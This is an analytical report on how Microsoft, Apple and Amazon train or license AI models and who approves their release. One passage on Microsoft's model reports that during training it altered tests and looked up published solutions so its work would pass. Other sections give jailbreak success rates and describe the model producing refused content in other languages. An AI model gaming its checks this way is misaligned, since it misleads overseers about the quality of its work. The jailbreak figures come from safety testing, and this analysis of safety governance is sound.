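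*Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the training run used 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total would be roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the level at which European law presumes systemic risk and about half of California's threshold. This estimate is rough, and the run would have crossed California's threshold if the chips had worked twice as fast.

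Suleyman's ambitions sound greater than those of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In June Suleyman said that Microsoft had to be able to train models "at the absolute frontier", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That autumn, at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, Nadella accepted that Microsoft's models would be three to six months behind the most capable ones if it could make them with 5% to 20% of the compute, according to Monitor's *Microsoft* (2026), a Slovenian report. *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* (Claessens, 2026), a French account, instead describes models six months behind at a fraction of the price.

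The two executives' factual claims are fairly compatible. GPT-5.6 came out by mid-July, so a Microsoft model that matched GPT-5.6's pre-training in October was about three months behind. It also needed further training before anyone could use it, and by November OpenAI was selling GPT-6 models. A quarter of the compute is also close to the top of Nadella's range.

A platform can keep building its own models much more cheaply if it accepts lagging behind the frontier labs. In the earlier break-even example, following the labs for a fifth of the development cost would lower the share of traffic that the platform must handle in-house from 40% to 8%. Real savings would be smaller because compute is only part of the development cost, and a follower still needs skilled researchers. In a December essay, Nadella urged companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a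 model (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). The advice is sensible, and it also serves Microsoft's interests because its own models are cheap and slightly behind.

### Why build with such a good licence

Microsoft's main cost when it uses an OpenAI model in Copilot is probably computing, so an in-house model can reduce that cost only if it is cheaper to run. Microsoft's Excel model is cheaper to run, partly because it is small and partly because it runs on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips as well as the newest ones.

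Suppose an OpenAI model costs Microsoft $1 per million tokens to run and a small in-house model costs 20 cents. If Microsoft processes 10¹⁵ tokens a year, moving all of them to the in-house model would save $0.8 billion a year. A small model that costs $100 million a year to develop would pay for itself by handling 12.5% of the traffic, but a development programme that costs $0.8 billion a year would have to replace OpenAI's model for all of it. Lower running costs therefore explain the Excel model well but explain MAI-Base-2 poorly, since it has 16 times as many active parameters.

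The saving is worth more when chips are scarce, because if Excel can run on an old chip, Microsoft can use a newer one for something more profitable. In a June interview with the technology site Stratechery, Nadella said that Microsoft had chosen not to sell raw computing capacity to many new AI labs, although it would have brought in easy revenue. *微软CEO深度访谈*, a Chinese account by 卜, reports that he preferred to keep the capacity for business customers, Microsoft's own applications and research.

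Microsoft has no such favourable terms with Anthropic. Suleyman told Bloomberg in June that Microsoft's bill from Anthropic was large and that he wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" it, as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI chief says the company wants to "eliminate" what it pays*. When Microsoft replaces an Anthropic model with its own, it avoids paying Anthropic's profit margin and also saves some computing. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors in July that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity". Microsoft may therefore gain more in the short run from replacing Anthropic's models than from replacing OpenAI's.

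Microsoft also has its own product data to train on, and it controls the software in which its models learn to use Excel. But it could use some of the same data to fine-tune OpenAI's models, so data alone doesn't explain why it trains from scratch. A stronger reason is that Microsoft can do whatever it likes with a model it owns. For example, it plans to license MAI-Base-2's weights to selected partners. In a September podcast interview, Nadella argued that businesses want to adapt models to their own data and keep control of the result (reproduced in Chinese in 林, 2026, *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*).

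The best explanations for MAI-Base-2 are that Microsoft wants independence after its licence ends in 2032 and a stronger bargaining position. The model would be hard to justify on current savings in Copilot. The licence has six years left, and Microsoft's new team took only seven months to present its first reasoning model, so Microsoft could apparently wait until 2030 and still have something ready. But it would be negotiating with OpenAI by then, and its alternative would be weak if it had never trained a large model.

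Microsoft's financial stake in OpenAI does little to discourage it from replacing OpenAI's models with its own. Since April, Microsoft has owed OpenAI no share of its revenue, so OpenAI probably loses very little when Microsoft uses its own model for a Copilot request. OpenAI would lose more if Microsoft persuaded Azure customers to switch to Microsoft's models, because those customers pay for OpenAI's. Microsoft's OpenAI shares would then lose some value, but Microsoft would keep more of what those customers spend.

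### Why Microsoft also buys from Anthropic

Buying from Anthropic gives Microsoft a second source of leading models while its own are still behind, and it gives OpenAI a rival inside Copilot. Microsoft risks replacing its dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Anthropic. The Stack describes the in-house models as protection against the kind of difficult relationship with Anthropic that Microsoft had come to have with OpenAI.

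Nadella similarly advises customers to use many models and have their own tests, so that they can tell whether they depend too heavily on one model. If a company swaps the underlying model and its test results get much worse, it is locked in. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that he described models as "an input" on the July earnings call. Microsoft benefits if customers agree, since it sells the office software and cloud services that they use with the models. Competition among the labs lowers the price Microsoft pays for models, while its own products remain difficult to replace.

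This approach is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's goal of paying Anthropic nothing. If Microsoft's models are three to six months behind, some customers will want a better model for their hardest work, and those requests are likely to be the most expensive. If 80% of requests moved in-house and each of the remaining 20% cost ten times as much as a routine one, Microsoft's bill for licensed models would fall by only about 29%. To eliminate the bill, Microsoft would have to catch up on difficult tasks or persuade its customers that they don't need the best model.

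## Who approves a model at Microsoft

When OpenAI supplied Microsoft's most capable models, a joint board of the two companies was supposed to review them before release. Microsoft's executives make the final decision on models the company trains itself. They follow a written policy, but its strictest tests apply only to models above certain sizes, and MAI Thinking 1 was probably too small to require them.

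### The board shared with OpenAI

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams gave the board written records of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also examined what the model could do.

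The board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the model as part of the finished product. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that used GPT-4, testers attacked both the model and the application. The company began with a limited preview, filtered the answers and capped the number of replies in a conversation.

But Microsoft had reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge and without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the allegation, which comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They report that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft stated in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4.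 Both accounts can be true if the review came after the test, but the companies had set up the board to review models before release.

If the report is accurate, the board gave OpenAI less control than it appeared to. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could probably run an early version without OpenAI's help. In that case, the board's approval mattered only if Microsoft chose to wait for it. This weakens the claim that a lab loses a working veto when a platform replaces the lab's models with its own, although a single test doesn't show that Microsoft routinely ignored the board.

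It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the process to change, and its February 2026 policy does not mention the board. Even if the board still reviews OpenAI's models, OpenAI has no obvious role in approving a model that Microsoft trained without OpenAI's technology.

### Which models the 2026 framework covers

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers a model if the frontier rules of the European Union, California or New York apply to it. It also covers any model that Microsoft has fine-tuned enough to pass the one-third test, whichever company trained the original. According to the framework's change log, Microsoft aligned its scope with the regulations in February 2026. Legal thresholds therefore now determine which models get Microsoft's additional tests, and a model just below those thresholds can fall outside both the regulations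 and the tests.

The framework doesn't cover a model from OpenAI or Anthropic that Microsoft fine-tunes lightly or not at all. This is reasonable if the lab has already tested the model for dangerous capabilities. An in-house model below the threshold has no outside lab to test it, so any testing has to come from Microsoft's general AI governance programme.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Microsoft also did more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, over 30% of which involved AI agents. Its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, so it probably examined only a small fraction of the products closely.

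### From benchmark scores to a release decision

Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It chooses tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, so that it can measure improvement. It repeats the screen at least every six months, because better tools or further training can make a model more capable.

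These scores are only indirect evidence of danger, and Microsoft says it wants to test for dangerous capabilities more directly as methods improve. Microsoft doesn't publish the score that sends a model to the next stage, and says in its framework only that this happens to any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities". If "frontier" means as good as the best current models, a model six months behind them might never reach that stage, even if it could do everything a frontier model could do six months earlier.

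The deeper assessment tests for specific dangerous capabilities. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Microsoft may also consider how much the model adds to what people can do with existing tools, including open-weight models. This comparison makes sense for a single release, but the standard can slip over time, because no model will seem to add much risk if each is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available.

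Microsoft then gives the model one of four risk levels for each capability:

| Risk level | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only public information, or doesn't answer | Gathers public information but can't usefully plan an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as coding that takes a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks such as phishing | Does a few hours' work but needs help with complex errors |
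| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker cause serious disruption | Does several days' work, or most coding at an expert's level |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a novice | Helps a novice exploit major weaknesses, or experts attack well-defended targets | Automates all AI research and development cheaply |

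Microsoft can release a model under its ordinary rules if the model's risk is rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and test the model again until the rating falls to medium or below. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing the model first to trusted users. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

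Refusals could plausibly stop a model from helping with weapons. They are much less useful against autonomy risks, because customers want a coding model that can do several days' work. Microsoft could limit which tools the model can use, but the company doesn't explain what would lower a high autonomy rating to medium.

In February 2026 Microsoft also added loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. It has not set risk levels for either and says it is still developing ways to test for them. Until it sets those levels, the requirement that a model be rated low or medium can't block a release because of either risk.

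Finally, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff must argue that the risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation are adequate. The executives also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, but no one outside Microsoft has to agree. The framework doesn't specify who the delegates can be, so outsiders can't tell whether the person who approves a model also has to meet a launch date. In its 2023 statement, Microsoft supported licensing for highly capable models, which would have given regulators some oversight of such decisions.

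### Whether MAI Thinking 1 was large enough

A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's technical report, gives 34.7 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens for the main training run:

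6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Microsoft then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code, which brought its total training compute to about 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 70% of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk and 7% of the threshold in California and New York law.

This total leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Reinforcement learning could have brought the total to the European threshold by adding about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 43% more. Microsoft reports that overhead took 51 hours, a tenth of the main run, so the run lasted about 21 days on 8,192 chips. Each chip therefore did roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the 4,864 chips in Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job would have done the extra computation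 in about 17 days. It would have taken longer in practice, because most of those chips were generating text, which usually uses them less efficiently.

So MAI Thinking 1 was probably below the European threshold, but not by enough to be certain. Microsoft seems to have treated it as an ordinary general-purpose model. It published the training data summary that European law requires for such models, and the *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) dates the model's arrival on the EU market to 12 August. The technical report says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities, which would show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, were outside the scope of the release.

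Microsoft can argue that its 2023 promise of independent tests for dangerous capabilities didn't cover MAI Thinking 1, because several competing models were more capable. But it put the model on sale without tests it had once described as part of a responsible release.

### What Microsoft did test

Microsoft did a lot of other safety work on MAI Thinking 1. During reinforcement learning, it scored answers partly with a model that predicts which ones people will prefer. In an audit, that model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Microsoft therefore gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke the policy, however helpful it was.

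Microsoft also penalised unnecessary refusals. Microsoft AI wrote in its announcement that its models "must not refuse legitimate requests under the guise of safety and compliance". This is reasonable because a model that won't discuss medicines or computer security is less useful to doctors and security teams. It could make the model less safe if staff interpreted "legitimate" too broadly, but the reward system prioritised the safety policy when it conflicted with avoiding refusals.

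Microsoft tested how the models responded to harmful and harmless requests across eight kinds of harm, and found that its own model struck a better balance than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of them. Its advantage on weapons of mass destruction was among its largest. But the test didn't measure how much the models could help an expert who got past their refusals. Microsoft also trained its model on the same policies it used for grading, which put Anthropic's model at a disadvantage.

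The comparison of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) is more informative. Microsoft used about 9,500 prompts, and the table shows how often they succeeded:

| Model | Single-step tricks | Combined tricks | Attacks that adapt to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Thinking 1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
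| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |

MAI Thinking 1 did about as well as the labs' models, even though the labs' results included their own filters. None of the four models resisted adaptive attacks well. If each attempt had an independent 26.8% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder to get through than others. Even so, refusals alone would be weak protection if a model had a truly dangerous capability.

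Microsoft's model team also ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 conversation turns. After fixes, the attacks' success rate in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22%, to just over three-quarters of its original level. Separate tests by the AI Red Team and outside vendors found that the model produced content in languages such as Yoruba, Telugu and Khmer that it reliably refused to produce in English. Microsoft says further training closed much of this gap.

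Each release candidate had to pass a set of safety tests and do no worse than the previous accepted version. Microsoft set the pass mark by comparing recent versions and finding the point where more safety would reduce usefulness too much or cause too many unnecessary refusals. This method suits everyday harms, for which some trade-off is unavoidable. It would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model that could help with a biological attack, because even the best available version might be too dangerous.

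### Whether a smaller model needs less scrutiny

Microsoft's framework deliberately exempts less capable models from the strictest tests, and the argument for doing so is strong for weapons-related risks. Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1 scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while DeepSeek V4 scored 90.1%. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it without monitoring, so an attacker would gain little by using Microsoft's. Thorough testing also requires scarce experts, who can do more good by testing the most capable models.

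The argument is weaker for accidents and misuse involving tools, because a smaller model may have the same users and access as the larger one it replaces. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) says that the company based its small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, on MAI Thinking 1. The coding model is now in GitHub Copilot, where it can reach millions of developers. It could delete the wrong file or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, even though it would be no help with a weapon.

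While training on programming tasks, Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1 sometimes looked for the published solution online or in the project's history, or altered the tests so that its work would pass. Microsoft restricted internet access, removed the later history and restored the test files before grading. This cheating was fairly harmless, but it shows why testing a model only in conversation is not enough if it will work as an agent.

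Yet the model team did not include tool use in its red-teaming. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's page in the company's Foundry catalogue, warns that Microsoft has not evaluated the model as a fully autonomous agent that acts on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. The company that builds the model into a product is responsible for securing any tools it connects. When that company is Microsoft, its product review may be the first thorough test of the model and tools together.

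Microsoft sometimes tests a small model extensively. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which finds and fixes security flaws, has only 5 billion active parameters. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes a four-part assessment: benchmarks of dangerous abilities, automated attacks drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations, tests by security experts, and a review by an independent company. The outside reviewers found no critical problems, but Microsoft still limited access to approved customers. Microsoft could likewise base the amount of testing for coding agents on what they can access as well as how capable they are.

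The case for lighter testing will be much harder to make for MAI-Base-2. At the rate per chip estimated above, its 38 days on 16,000 chips would come to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than half of the earlier rough estimate but more than twice the European threshold, so a finished model based on it should go through the framework. The partners that license its weights could also train the model to stop refusing, and a medium rating that depended on those refusals would then no longer hold.

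## Apple builds Siri on Google's models

Apple spent years training models for its own devices, but they weren't good enough for a new Siri, so it turned to Google. Siri's most capable model now runs in Google's data centres, but Apple controls the software and Google can't read what users ask. This gives Apple much of the control that Microsoft gets from training its own models, though Apple still relies on a lab for the hardest part of the work.

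### The Siri that Apple couldn't finish

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in June 2024. Apple's own models ran most of these features. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the next versions of these models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Apple built them for tasks such as summarising notifications and rewriting text, not for general conversation.

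From December 2024, Siri could pass broader questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT if the user agreed. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and decided which requests the model would refuse. Apple hid users' IP addresses, and OpenAI agreed not to store requests from people who hadn't connected a ChatGPT account.

The Decoder reported that Apple switched off some of its own AI features, including notification summaries, soon after launch because they were inaccurate. Apple also postponed a Siri upgrade planned for spring 2025 after internal tests showed high error rates. Some American customers sued over the missing upgrade, and Apple settled in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again*. The delay shows that Apple will hold back a product that fails its tests, but these tests measured whether Siri worked, not whether it was dangerous.

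The Decoder attributed Apple's slow progress partly to a shortage of computing capacity. Apple also lost Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built its models, to Meta in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that about 100 engineers went with him, though that number is unconfirmed. In December, Apple put its software chief, Craig Federighi, in charge of its AI teams. According to AppleInsider, Federighi had already pushed for an outside model because he believed Apple's couldn't compete with Google's.

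### What Apple bought

In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base Apple's next models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). They did not disclose the price. TechBriefly (2026) cites press reports of about $1 billion, and adds that the deal is not exclusive and that Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. heise online's *Federighi and Apple's AI Ambitions* describes a multi-billion-dollar deal. The two reports could both be right if Apple pays $1 billion a year.

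Apple presented five models that June:

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | The device | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Apple's most capable devices | Siri's new voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Servers with Apple's chips | Requests that need a quick answer from a larger model |
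| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | 1.2 trillion, according to press reports | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, using tools |

The reported size of Cloud Pro comes from *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026), and Apple has not confirmed the figure.

It is unclear how much of these models is Google's work. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters that Apple trained the first four on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's best Gemini models. This is distillation, which Microsoft avoided when it trained MAI Thinking 1. Subramanya described Cloud Pro's quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models". Federighi said Apple uses none of the models Google offers its customers, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation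 Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). That doesn't rule out Apple using a special version of Gemini, and NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google".

Apple says that all five models had a common starting point, but not whether that was Gemini's weights. It also says that it did much of the early training on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) studied Core Advanced from outside by measuring what it read from disk and how it split up text. Core Advanced uses the same vocabulary of 262,144 tokens as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. Apple would need that vocabulary if it had started from a Google model, but it would also help with distillation, because one model can imitate another's predictions more easily if both split text the same way.

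The design of Core Advanced is more clearly Apple's own. A phone or laptop doesn't have enough spare memory for a normal model with 20 billion parameters, so Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps. A small part of the model picks the sections that seem most useful for the request, and the device loads only those into memory. On a Mac, Simon found that Apple's model and its safety filters held 2 GiB of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 GiB for a similar open model. Apple's model also used about a third of the energy of the best open model he tried, but it came last of four on maths problems.

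Apple has a strong financial reason to build small models even if it buys the large one. Requests that run on a phone cost Apple almost nothing, because the phone's owner pays for the chip and the electricity. If phones handled 10¹⁵ tokens a year that would otherwise cost Apple $1 per million on a server, Apple would save $1 billion, about the reported price of the licence. Server requests are expensive enough that Apple limits how many images people can generate each day.

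### What Google can see

Cloud Pro runs on Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed in 2024 to answer requests without keeping them. The phone encrypts each request and sends it only to a server that can prove it is running Apple-approved software. The server decrypts the request in a protected part of its chips, encrypts the answer and keeps no copy.

Until June 2026, the system ran only in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the same privacy rules apply on Google's machines and that no one has special access to a running server. Google's account, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), also says that data stays encrypted and isolated while the chips process it. Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses, to make it harder to slip in a compromised machine. Some protections were not ready in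 June, and Apple planned to add them over the summer.

Google can inspect the software because Apple promised to publish it, but neither company can read the requests. This is excellent for privacy, but it rules out the abuse monitoring that labs do on their own services.

Apple therefore has to catch misuse while the model is answering. Suppose its filters block 90% of attempts to get a dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If a lab closed the account after three blocked attempts, the chance would fall to 27%. Filters that check one request at a time may also miss a dangerous project split into harmless-looking questions. Apple could have each phone count blocked requests without revealing their content, but its launch material doesn't describe such a system.

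### Who decides what Siri refuses

Apple seems to make the main decisions about refusals. It has its own list of sensitive subjects, trains the models to handle them in each language, and adds separate filters it calls guardrail models. Simon found two small safety models on the Mac, one for text and one that also handles images. They appear to screen requests before Core Advanced answers. Because they run separately, Apple can update them without changing the main model.

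Google still has some indirect influence. A model trained on Gemini's answers may pick up Gemini's behavior, including which requests it tends to refuse. Apple can then change that behavior with further training, and neither company has said that Google must approve the result.

Apple also decides when to replace or withdraw a model. Its devices reject server software that Apple hasn't approved, so Google can't update Cloud Pro on its own. Google could presumably stop Cloud Pro by shutting down the machines it runs on, but that wouldn't affect the other four models. The contract isn't public and may give Google rights neither company has mentioned, such as the right to ban certain uses.

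Apple has less control over what other companies do with its models. It publishes acceptable-use requirements for developers whose apps call them (cited in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, 2026), but any script on a Mac can use Core Advanced without going through Apple's app review. The risk is fairly small because the model is weak, and Apple advises developers not to use it for code, basic maths or logical reasoning. Apple has also stopped letting developers add their own adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves, which leaves developers fewer ways to weaken its refusals.

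### Which safety promises apply

Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, a year after the first companies did. It did not sign the Seoul commitments or the European Code of Practice, so it has never volunteered to publish a safety framework like Google's and Microsoft's. Apple doesn't claim that Cloud Pro beats the best models already available, so the White House promises about particular models don't cover Cloud Pro.

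If Subramanya is right about its quality, Cloud Pro may be advanced enough to fall under the Seoul commitments, but Apple, which releases it, hasn't signed them. Google has, but could argue that its promises cover only the models it releases itself. Neither company has announced that Google's safety framework applies to Apple's models, and Apple refers only to its own four principles for responsible AI. In those principles, Apple promises to look for possible misuse during design and testing, but it sets no level of danger at which it would stop a release.

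Google's tests of Gemini are still useful evidence. If Gemini can't help a novice make a weapon, a model that learned from it and is no more capable probably can't either. But tests of Gemini's refusals reveal much less about Siri, because Apple has trained the models further and put its own filters around them. Google's tests also can't show how an assistant that can act in the user's apps responds to instructions in a malicious email. Apple is in the best position to test that.

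Apple has published little about such tests. In its June announcement, it said that people had tested the models for harmful behaviour, with help from native speakers, and reported "significant progress" but gave no safety scores. It did give figures for quality. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%, and they were about 10% more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with AFM 3 Cloud's. Apple promised to publish a technical report later that summer. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced. A model card is the standard summary of what a model is and how it performs.

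Microsoft published more about the safety of MAI Thinking 1, including how often jailbreaks succeeded. Apple is more open about privacy. It pays outside researchers to find flaws and plans to let them test live servers. A similar programme could let outsiders look for dangerous capabilities in Cloud Pro.

Apple's and Google's legal duties depend on facts that neither company has published. Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, did not launch in Europe at first because of regulatory issues. If Apple offers Cloud Pro there under its own name, Apple will probably count as the provider even if Google did most of the training. The model would have passed the European systemic-risk threshold if it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, as MAI Thinking 1 was, and had more than about 56 billion active parameters. That number is under 5% of the model's reported size, so the active parameters could easily be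 above or below it. In California, either company would probably have to report on the model only if its own share of the training passed the state's threshold.

### A lasting purchase or a bridge

The case that Apple will keep buying is strong. The licence costs far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars its rivals have committed to AI infrastructure, and Apple hasn't suffered much from not matching that spending. The blogger John Gruber told AFP that Apple was betting it could benefit from AI without spending on that scale. *Inside the Siri overhaul* (Cheng, 2026) reports that John Ternus, who took over from Tim Cook as chief executive in September 2026, has publicly backed the company's emphasis on privacy and close integration with its devices. That approach doesn't require Apple to train a frontier model.

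Apple also seems to want to be able to change suppliers. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that code in September's test versions of Apple's software suggests users may be able to replace Siri AI with other assistants. If users switched, a lab would again decide what their assistant refuses.

But Apple has kept its model team, which was still focused on developing Apple's own models after the reorganisation, AppleInsider reported in December 2025. Apple also still runs its own servers alongside Google's, an arrangement InfoQ (2026) describes as an expansion and not a migration. In July 2026 Apple was reportedly in talks with PrismML, a startup that claims it can run very large models on an iPhone (MacDailyNews, *Apple eyes PrismML to run huge AI models directly on iPhone*, 2026). If PrismML's technology worked, Apple could move more requests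 off Google's machines, though it might still need a lab to help train the model.

News from autumn 2026 doesn't show whether Apple will replace Google's models with its own. Cheng describes internal pressure to catch up with competitors, and AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) covers a report that executives still disagree. Apple is working on an AI agent, but *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (Chawake, 2026) warns that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind. This pressure could lead Apple to spend more on its own models, but it is also a good reason to buy one that already works.

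Apple will most likely continue to build small models and buy the largest one for at least a few years. As with Qualcomm's modems, a long licence doesn't rule out a later replacement, though Gemini is improving faster than modems did, which makes it harder to match. Apple's small models are also trained on Gemini's outputs, so if Apple left Google it would have to replace that training data as well as Cloud Pro. A large Apple model trained without Google's help would be better evidence that the arrangement is temporary.

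### Control without a frontier model of its own

Apple gained control over Siri's answers when it moved from OpenAI's service to models it could adapt and run itself.

| | ChatGPT in Siri | Cloud Pro | Models on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained it | OpenAI | Apple and Google | Apple, with Gemini's outputs |
| Who runs it | OpenAI | Apple, on Google's machines | The user's device |
| Who can read requests | OpenAI | Neither Apple nor Google | Neither Apple nor Google |
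| Who sets the refusals | OpenAI | Apple | Apple |
| Who can withdraw it | OpenAI or Apple | Apple, or Google by ending the hosting | Apple |

A platform can therefore take over deployment decisions without matching a lab's research. It needs permission to adapt the lab's model and a way to run it that the lab can't monitor. If it can also train smaller models on the model's outputs, it becomes even more independent, because the lab can't switch those models off. Few platforms could negotiate all of this. Apple had several labs to choose from, and it controls access to the iPhone, where Google already pays tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine.

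Google still has some power over Apple. Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks becoming too dependent on a competitor, and Google had already given its own users many of the features Apple announced in June. Google could ask for more money when the contract ends, or keep its best models for Android. But either move would risk its search deal with Apple, which is probably worth much more to Google than the licence fee.

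That kind of power helps Google negotiate over price but is much less useful in an emergency. If Apple gave Siri a dangerous new ability, Google might not learn of it until the public did. Google could then complain, refuse to supply the next version of Gemini, or try to end the hosting. Ending the hosting would also cut off millions of people using Siri for ordinary things. A lab that ran the model itself could block the dangerous requests instead.

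## Amazon, Anthropic and what a lab can refuse

Amazon trains its own models, called Nova, but it also earns money when customers use other companies' models. It sells models from many developers through its cloud marketplace, Bedrock, and has invested billions of dollars in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Amazon replaced Claude with Nova, it would lose some of that income. Anthropic, which has a say in how people use Claude, would have none in how they use Nova. Three disputes in 2026 give some idea of how much that say matters.

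### Amazon's investments and its own models

Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when Anthropic announced in 2026 that Amazon would invest another $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more later. More than 100,000 customers were then using Claude through Amazon's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. If Amazon makes every possible payment, it will have invested $83 billion in the two labs.

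Some of this money will come back to Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs. Amazon therefore gains from the labs' growth as an investor, a cloud provider and a chip supplier. Moving traffic to Nova would save Amazon less than the lab's profit margin, because Amazon already receives part of that margin in other ways.

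Amazon uses both its own models and other companies' in its products. Its new version of Alexa, Alexa+, introduced in February 2025, used a router to choose among several models, including Nova and Claude. The agreement with OpenAI adds customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. It is unclear how much of Alexa's traffic each company's models now handle.

Nova is probably behind the labs' best models. Amazon advertises its "price performance", a phrase companies usually use for a model that is good for the money. When Amazon published test results for Nova Premier, then its most capable model, the comparison was with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The OpenAI deal is better evidence than an old benchmark, because a company that already had the best model for its own apps would have little reason to ask a lab to build others.

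### How Amazon tests Nova

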